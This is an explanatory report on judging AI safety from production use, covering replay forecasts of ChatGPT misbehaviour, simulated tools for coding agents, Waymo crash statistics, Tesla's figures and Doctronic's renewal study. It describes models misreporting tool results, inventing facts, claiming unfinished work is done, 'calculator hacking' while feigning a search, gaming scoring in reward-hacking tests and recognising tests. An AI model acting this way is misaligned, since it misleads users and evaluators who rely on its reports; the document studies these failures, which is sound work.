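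Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers removed identifying details. They left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so the results may not hold for those uses.

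They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, including hate, self-harm, help with violent crime, and encouragement of unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or unhelpful behavior, such as inventing facts, misreporting what a tool returned, presenting unfinished work as finished, and asking for needless confirmation. One of the nine is a remark in the model's reasoning that it is being tested.

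The researchers froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at what the model had done in real use, but they ran the method in retrospect for the earlier releases.

### What the forecasts got right

Before releasing a model, a company wants to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared their replay forecasts with forecasts from OpenAI's usual set of hard prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The hard prompts cover nine kinds of harmful content, and the comparison spanned three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27 combinations of category and release. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

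The margin is less decisive than it looks. Three of the six misses for the hard prompts were in the extremism category, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any hard prompt, so the results indicated no change. Over all 27 combinations, replay was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. Only four of the 13 large changes occurred with GPT-5.4, the release with frozen forecasts. Replay was right about all four, and the hard prompts about two.

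Replayed conversations were far harder to recognize as tests than standard tests were. The researchers had separate runs of GPT-5.2 read whole transcripts and decide whether each was real use or a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. For the standard tests, which included coding tasks, mathematics problems and tests of deception, it did so 98.9% to 100% of the time, depending on the test. The model's reasoning suggested that it usually relied on format, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with school assignments.

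A tester should want an agent to suspect a test equally often in testing and in use, and suspicion to affect it in the same way in both. By the formula above, the test result then needs no correction.

The researchers also looked for reasoning about how someone would check or score the model's work. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones, but in 62% of the tests for scheming and 76% of the tests for reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring. A monitor model rated how much this reasoning affected the model's decisions, from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use. These ratings are weaker evidence than steering experiments because they depend on one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, but they suggest the effect on standard tests can be large.

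This comparison is limited because GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that an older model began, and it might detect that the earlier replies aren't in its own style.

Replay can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught this before release. However, it was the only significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT that they knew of during the period, and it was rather easy to catch because it was fairly common.

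Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misbehaviour. They take this as evidence that no new type occurs in more than about one reply in 35,000. The rule of three would give a limit almost seven times lower, but it applies only if the grader catches every case. The researchers assumed only that they would detect a behaviour that appeared at least ten times.

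### What the forecasts got wrong

Overall, the researchers' replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that the real rates would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, the model before it. Replay was closer to the real rates in 11 of the 20 categories, and the old rates were closer in nine. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both methods.

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
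|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Before the release, Williams and colleagues registered a formal test that scores a forecast by how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true. Replay scored slightly worse than the old rates because its large errors on invented facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success on tool results.

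Replay did better in the categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the old rates in 8 of 11. But a company can't know before release which categories those will be. The 12 out of 13 result has the same problem, because the researchers selected those cases by what happened afterwards.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, with 1.7 cases predicted per 100,000 replies and 35.2 observed. The forecast was 21 times too low, and it predicted a steep fall, but the behaviour became three times as common. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the replay setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors, and without its faults the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main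 fault was generating replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected. A company could look for such faults before a release by replaying its current model on its own conversations and comparing the results with the real rates, which it already knows.

The forecast for emotional reliance was a small fall, but the real rate rose about two and a half times. This miss matters after the GPT-4o episode because emotional reliance is one of the categories closest to flattery. Replay also regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user and a model influence each other over weeks. The researchers simulated several turns in early experiments, but the forecasts didn't meaningfully improve.

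The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence further. Williams and colleagues registered their first set on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the replay setup more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. They first looked at the real results the next day. They then found and corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the forecasts against.

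| Version of the forecasts | Closer than the old rates | p-value | Closer than the hard prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing the results | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after correcting the mistakes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-value is the probability of a score at least this favourable to replay if replay were no better than the alternative, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The only forecasts that predate the release didn't clearly beat either alternative. The p-value for the final comparison with the hard prompts is just under 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, because replay would have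 looked much stronger if they had reported only the April one.

Changes in what people ask are another source of error. The rates of many misbehaviours varied more from week to week under a single model than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. That would help with gradual shifts, but not with predicting how people will use features that don't exist yet.

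Finally, replay can miss rare failures, as can any other test that counts them. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, an approach related to the statistical methods for estimating rare failures.

### Agents that use tools

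Replaying a chat requires only text, but replaying an agent's work also requires simulating the results of its actions. If the customer-service agent's new model looks up an order, the replay has to return the record as it stood on the day of the original conversation, and no money should move if the model issues a refund. A coding agent that edits files and sends network requests can take hundreds of such steps in a single task. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

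Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having a second language model play the part of the tools. They tested the idea on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 redid the last part, and GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools. To make its answers realistic, the researchers gave the simulator four aids:

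- the record of the original task, so that an identical command could get an identical answer, including any error message
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could actually run commands
- a searchable collection of real tool responses from other tasks
- read-only access to network services.

Another model then judged which of two endings to the same task was real and which was simulated. Without the aids, it chose the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

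That is an impressive result for a hard problem, but it measures realism only as judged by one model. The judge was based on GPT-5.4, which also simulated the tools, and a more capable judge might detect differences that it missed. Small differences can matter because an unexpected tool failure often triggers misbehaviour. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the misbehaviour rates were similar to the real ones. This is a useful check on the simulator, but it is an easier task than forecasting how a new model will behave.

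### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers usually can't see a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that people contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. Forecasts from these replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

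*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. In that study, 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is too imprecise to show whether a model meets a strict limit, but precise enough to distinguish failures that happen once in 1,000 replies from those that happen once in 100,000. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate, even though the original conversations long predate that model.

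Outsiders face a second disadvantage because companies seldom release a model's full written reasoning, which can show whether a false statement was deliberate. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonest and similar conduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as misreporting tool results and claiming that unfinished work is done, as for the other categories. WildChat contains little agent work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A buyer of a customer-service agent that looks up orders and pays refunds should therefore put little weight on a good result from WildChat.

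WildChat is public, so anyone can use it to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. GPT-5.4 is itself an OpenAI model and may have favoured the other OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll offer two possible explanations for the agreement. A model's behaviour in ordinary chats may give some indication of how it behaves when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as invented facts and poor instruction-following, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare and serious failures.

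## When does a record of production use count as evidence?

A record of real use avoids the doubt about whether tests resemble reality, and it can be much larger than any test programme. Safety engineers use the term *proven in use* for the argument that a component that has run for years in the field without failing is reliable enough for a new job where a failure could hurt somebody. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, includes guidance on how much operating history this argument needs.

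Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a common mistake. A company wants to build an existing operating system into equipment that may fail at most once in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, it needs 30 million hours without a failure for 95% confidence. Its logs show about 100 million, so it concludes that the operating system is reliable enough. Ladkin and Littlewood object that the formula works only if the new job presents the same inputs as the old one, equally often, and if somebody noticed every failure, neither of which can be established by counting hours.

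For example, critical software may have a maintenance mode, which engineers enter with a special combination of inputs and in which the software stops doing its normal job. The operating history usually leaves this mode out. If the same combination occurs now and then in the new job, the software will fail now and then, however long its record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their program didn't depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Years of use in places with good reception would not have revealed this dependence.

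Ladkin and Littlewood require the inputs to be identical, not just similar, and admit that they can't see how anyone could demonstrate this in practice. Their strictness makes sense when the limit is one failure in 10 million hours, because a single unexpected kind of input can cause all the failures the limit allows. A company that claims only that its system fails a fifth as often as people do has more room for error. For such a claim, it is more useful to ask how badly a condition would have to be violated to change the conclusion.

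### Five conditions

The same reasoning gives five conditions that any production record must meet to count as evidence. The table applies them to the customer-service vendor's claim that it has served two million shoppers without a serious incident.

| Condition | How the vendor's record could violate it |
|---|---|
| People notice and report failures | A shopper never learns that the agent gave a stranger her address |
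| The company counts exposure | It counts registered shoppers instead of conversations |
| Future use resembles past use | A pharmacy chain buys an agent that has only handled clothing orders |
| The system has not materially changed | The vendor switched to a newer model in May |
| Any comparison group is fair | Human staff handle only the complaints that the agent couldn't resolve |

If people notice a share d of the failures and the company overstates usage by a factor of m, the true failure rate is m/d times the reported one. In OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update, d was very low for flattery because users liked the flattery.

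### Waymo's miles and crashes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has an unusually well-documented production record. Its online safety hub covers 271.3 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The hub counts crashes regardless of fault and compares Waymo's total with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply the counts below.

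| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals allow only for chance in Waymo's own count, not for errors in the benchmark.

Waymo's record counts exposure well. No federal rule requires companies to disclose their mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily while other companies do not. Outsiders have to trust Waymo's total, but a small error would hardly matter. Waymo would have to report 5.6 times its true mileage to conceal an injury rate equal to that of human drivers. For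 companies that publish no mileage, researchers can study only which types of crash are most common. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files federal reports, but its method can't show how often the cars crash.

The record also captures failures well, if a failure means a crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report all such crashes, and the cars' sensors make them hard to miss. By contrast, about a third of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police.

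Reporting of minor crashes is less consistent. Until June 2025, companies had to report any crash that damaged property. Now they can leave out some crashes that hurt nobody and cause less than $1,000 of damage, depending on which vehicle struck the other. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that it stopped publishing a comparison with human drivers for minor crashes because no human data use the same threshold. A drop in raw totals after the change could therefore reflect the new rule rather than safer driving.

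### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark in four steps:

1. They collect police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A Waymo's record is comparable to the second figure. Nationally, the difference is between 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.
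3. For injury crashes, they raise the human figure to allow for the 32% that nobody reports. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly harder on Waymo.
4. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes.

The human mileage data are annual averages, so the comparison between Waymo and human drivers can't account for time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night. The human benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers, so it compares Waymo with existing traffic rather than with a sober, attentive driver.

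Waymo's own researchers published the method in peer-reviewed journals. In their first comparison, over 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. A later comparison covered 56.7 million miles, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

The insurer Swiss Re used liability claims as evidence instead. Its peer-reviewed study of 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property-damage claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, and no injury claims. A follow-up over 25 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the gap. But Swiss Re worked with Waymo on this research, and three of the first study's six authors also co-wrote Waymo's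 crash papers.

Critics have asked for more independent work, Quartz reports, and IIHS has since provided some. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined every federal report on highly automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads left 736. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash. Only 22% met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver.

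Over about 50 million miles, there were 68% fewer crashes than with human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer injury crashes. The judgements are subjective, the companies wrote the descriptions and redacted parts of nearly all of them, and Waymo supplied the mileage. But the researchers chose the standard themselves and still found a large difference.

The IIHS study also provides a check on Waymo's benchmark. The next table applies the study's human injury-crash rates to Waymo's mileage through June 2026, after the same correction for unreported crashes.

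| City | Waymo's injury crashes | Expected, Waymo's benchmark | Expected, IIHS rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 52 | 180 | 180 |
| San Francisco | 55 | 553 | 154 |
| Los Angeles | 58 | 167 | 171 |
| Austin | 11 | 68 | 44 |
| Total | 176 | 968 | 549 |

The benchmarks agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, and nearly all of the difference comes from San Francisco. This is probably because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, whereas Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's choice is reasonable, since driving in a quiet suburb is a poor comparison for driving downtown, but it means that more than half of the expected injury crashes depend on the adjustment for one city. With the IIHS rates, which are from 2021 to 2024, the reduction across the four cities would be 68% instead of 82%.

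Waymo announced in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. That claim is too confident because the number is an estimate that assumes one injured person per avoided crash, and using the IIHS rates would lower the estimate for the four cities from about 790 avoided crashes to about 370.

Another objection is that many Waymos have nobody inside to be hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not a Waymo is occupied. The similar reductions in airbag deployments and injuries support this reply.

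Front-to-rear crashes make up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and some people also suspect that cautious robotaxis cause such crashes by braking unexpectedly. The reduction in these crashes is 48%, well below the 96% at intersections. IIHS found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into human-driven cars, though that difference could be due to chance. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymo was at fault, it had almost always been too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

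### How much can three serious crashes show?

The 95% reduction in serious crashes gets the most attention, but it depends on the smallest count. Waymo's figures through March 2026 gave a reduction of 94.05%, or 47 fewer crashes. If E is the number expected from human drivers, then

0.9405 × E = 47

so E is about 50, and Waymo had about three.

A count of three is compatible with a range of underlying rates. If Waymo's true rate would produce an average of 8.77 serious crashes over that distance, three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. If it would produce an average of 0.62, three or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 50, the number expected from human drivers, puts Waymo's rate between 1.2% and 17.5% of the human rate, a reduction of 82% to 99%. The same calculation works for the updates before and after this one, using Waymo's 2025 figures for the earlier update.

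| Data through | Driverless miles | Waymo | Benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 3 | 38 | 92% | 77% to 98% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 3 | 50 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The reduction rose from 92% to 95% because Waymo added 100 million miles and recorded no new serious crashes. That is good evidence, but it may slightly overstate the reduction. Waymo takes the severity of an injury from police reports, which it has to request, and marks a crash as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. If five such crashes turned out to be serious, Waymo would still be far safer than the benchmark, but the count of serious crashes would rise to eight and the reduction would fall to 86%, with an interval of 73% to 94%.

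Figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. The hub lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where human drivers would be expected to have about two over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

Three later crashes could double the total. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of a September 2026 collision in Los Angeles, in which a speeding SUV crossed three lanes and hit a Waymo that was slowing down. The Machine Record has a similar report from Atlanta in October. Both reports mention alleged serious injuries. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a November 16 crash in Phoenix, in which a speeding vehicle hit a stopped Waymo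 and pushed it into another, and one person suffered life-threatening injuries. None of these accounts suggests that a Waymo drove badly, but if police reports confirm the injuries, the crashes should still count, because the benchmark also includes human drivers who did nothing wrong.

### What do the miles show about deaths?

Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small to detect a difference from human drivers, but a rough comparison is possible. In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, or about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes it has counted were fatal.

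| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo | 95% upper bound, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 105% |
| 3 | 129% |

IIHS found no fatal crashes through 2024, but at least two followed in 2025. In January, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the other vehicles died. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit the rider.

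With two fatal crashes, the record narrowly fails to show that Waymos are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymos have driven nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure assumed no deaths. The estimate of six expected crashes may also be too high. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymos also do more of their driving on slow roads, a fair benchmark would include fewer deaths.

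### New software

The 271.3 million miles come from many software versions. Under Littlewood's strict rule, the count would restart from zero with each release. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a month-old release has driven about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have had between three and four serious crashes over that distance. Even if the release had none, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate would be only slightly below the human rate.

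Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool versions when they study safety equipment, and that splitting the data would make the results less precise. It decides whether a new release is ready in a separate review beforehand. The crash data also provide some direct evidence that the updates have not made the record worse. Subtracting the December 2025 totals from the June 2026 totals leaves about 61 injury crashes, compared with 358 expected. That is an 83% reduction, about the same as before. A release that made injury crashes much more common across the fleet would probably have made this reduction noticeably smaller.

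A fault that rarely injures anyone would not show up in a record of injuries. A Waymo software release of August 20, 2025 introduced a fault in how the cars behaved around school buses, according to the company's recall. Waymo began to correct it with its release of November 5. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week at the time, so the faulty versions drove roughly 22 million miles. The other 249 million miles in the record were driven by other versions, so they are not evidence about the faulty ones.

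### New cities and roads

Waymo's record in Atlanta is the best evidence that its performance carries over to new places. In its first 5.4 million miles there, Waymo had 86% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. It now operates in more than ten cities and plans to start driverless operation in others, including Denver. The cities in the published comparison get almost no snow, so the record provides no direct evidence about how Waymo would perform in a Denver winter.

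The comparison also doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in California in November 2025. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that some Waymos failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in April and May 2026. The company paused freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 3,900 cars. It resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In the autumn, CBS News reports, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its vehicles an "imminent hazard to public safety."

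Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway service in other states too. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled the previous year as the fleet grew. That finding is compatible with the ban, because a car can have few crashes overall and still be dangerous to people working on a closed road.

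Unusual conditions can also affect many cars at once. In May 2026, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. Its cars have also shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. The intervals above assume that crashes are independent, which is a good approximation when a speeding driver hits a Waymo, but would be a poor one if a flood exposed the same software fault in hundreds of cars on the same afternoon.

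### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a self-driving Waymo going around a stopped school bus. Austin's school district then documented 19 illegal passes by Waymos since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The regulator thought there had probably been other cases, given how much Waymo drives. In December, Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars.

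*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* traces the fault to Waymo's effort to keep its cars from holding up buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as an obstruction and drive on to clear the road.

The crash statistics could hardly have revealed that Waymos were illegally passing school buses. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, the 19 passes in Austin would have caused 0.019 injuries on average, too few to notice in a record with 183 injury crashes. The passes became known because bystanders, bus cameras and a school district recorded them, and it is unclear how many went unrecorded. Crash statistics would also leave out a Waymo that blocks an ambulance without touching it. Andrew Hawkins of The Verge reported in March 2026 that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

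In response, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). That rate is good evidence about pedestrians in general, but very little of the driving behind it involved stopped school buses. Peña also said he believed the update had made Waymo better than human drivers around school buses. To support that, Waymo would need to count how often its cars and human drivers meet a stopped school bus, and how often each drives past it.

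Human drivers may well do badly on this measure. On January 12, 2026, after the update, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote employee whether the bus had active signals. The employee wrongly answered no, and the Waymo drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo's record also reflects the work of its remote staff, so a change in their training or workload could affect safety without any change to the software.

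On November 9, 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is weak evidence of improvement, because police can only cite violations they learn about. This case and the return of construction-zone failures after the June recall support Littlewood's caution about assuming that a repair has worked.

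### Tesla's published comparisons

Tesla has published figures from production use for much longer than Waymo, but they support much weaker conclusions. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, compared with a US average of one per 702,000 miles, an apparent ninefold advantage.

Tesla counts only crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, whereas the national average covers all police-reported crashes. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag, and that gaps in Tesla's data kept the company from learning of every crash. If the national average included only that 18%, it would be about one crash for every 3.9 million miles, and the ninefold advantage would shrink to a factor of 1.6. Drivers also use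 Autopilot largely on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, so a fair comparison might shrink the advantage further or eliminate it.

A person has to supervise Autopilot, so its record reflects the safety of the driver and the software together. It can't show how safe the software would be alone, which is what matters for Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi. NHTSA opened an investigation of the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, the Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026. Neither an investigation nor the number of crash reports is a finding of a defect. Tesla accounts for most federal crash reports on driver-assistance systems, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

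IIHS could test Waymo's claim because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city and year. To make a similar check possible, Tesla would have to publish how far its cars drive without supervision, and on which kinds of road.

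## How have vendors' figures fared when outsiders checked them?

Several well-known vendor figures fell sharply when outsiders checked them, usually because the outsiders measured something different. The strongest kind of check is *external validation*, a test by people other than the maker, on data the maker did not choose. Researchers and regulators tend to examine products that somebody already doubts, so the best-known cases show how figures go wrong but not how often.

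### Doctronic's 99.2%

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic, whose AI system asks patients about their health and medicines and authorises the renewal if it finds no problem. The service costs $4 and covers about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Utah law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals, but a state programme can waive rules so that companies can test new technology.

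Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 online urgent-care consultations. According to its proposal, the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. The proposal is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all sides signed in October 2025.

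Both figures come from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a paper whose eight authors include Doctronic's two founders. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press story in the Philadelphia Inquirer, reported in July 2026 that the paper was still the only publication about the technology and that nobody had independently reviewed it. The proposal adds that experts preferred Doctronic's diagnosis in 36.1% of the mismatched cases. Only 97 mismatches would fit both that percentage and the paper's match rate, so the diagnoses matched in 403 of 500 cases, or 80.6%. The article gives the same result as 80%.

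A 99.2% match in 500 cases means four mismatches. With four failures, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 9.2, so the 95% upper bound on the mismatch rate is 9.2/500, or about 1.8%. The study's results are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 18 mismatches per 1,000 urgent-care cases, though the observed rate was eight per 1,000.

That is still a low rate, but it is weak evidence about renewals, partly because matching treatment plans is an easy test. Doctronic and the clinician gave different diagnoses in 97 cases but different plans in only four, so in at least 93 cases the plans counted as matching despite different diagnoses. This can be reasonable, since a cold and a mild sinus infection may both call for rest and painkillers. A renewal concerns one drug at one dose, so two different judgements are less likely to lead to the same treatment.

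The two tasks also depend on different information. An urgent-care patient can usually describe their new complaint, but whether to renew a prescription often depends on changes the patient hasn't noticed. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledged that incomplete information generally matters most in the care of chronic conditions, which is what the pilot covers. Doctronic checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions, but the memo notes that this doesn't reliably include laboratory results, blood-pressure trends or notes from recent visits. If a woman takes metformin for diabetes and her kidneys have weakened since her last blood test, she may feel well and answer every question honestly, and the system would have no information suggesting a problem.

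Finally, agreement is easy to achieve when one answer is nearly always right. If doctors would renew 95 of every 100 prescriptions, a program that approved everything would agree with them 95% of the time and miss every patient who needed a doctor. A useful study would report separately how the system handled requests that doctors would refuse. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

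### What would 250 clean reviews show?

Part 3C of Doctronic's proposal sets out three phases, in which doctors check less and less of the system's work.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | 95% bound if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it | 1.2% |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | 0.3% |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number of renewals |

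A service that handled 100,000 renewals a year could make up to 1,200 bad ones at the phase 1 bound. Pooling the first two phases would lower the bound to 0.24%, but only if the system stayed the same throughout.

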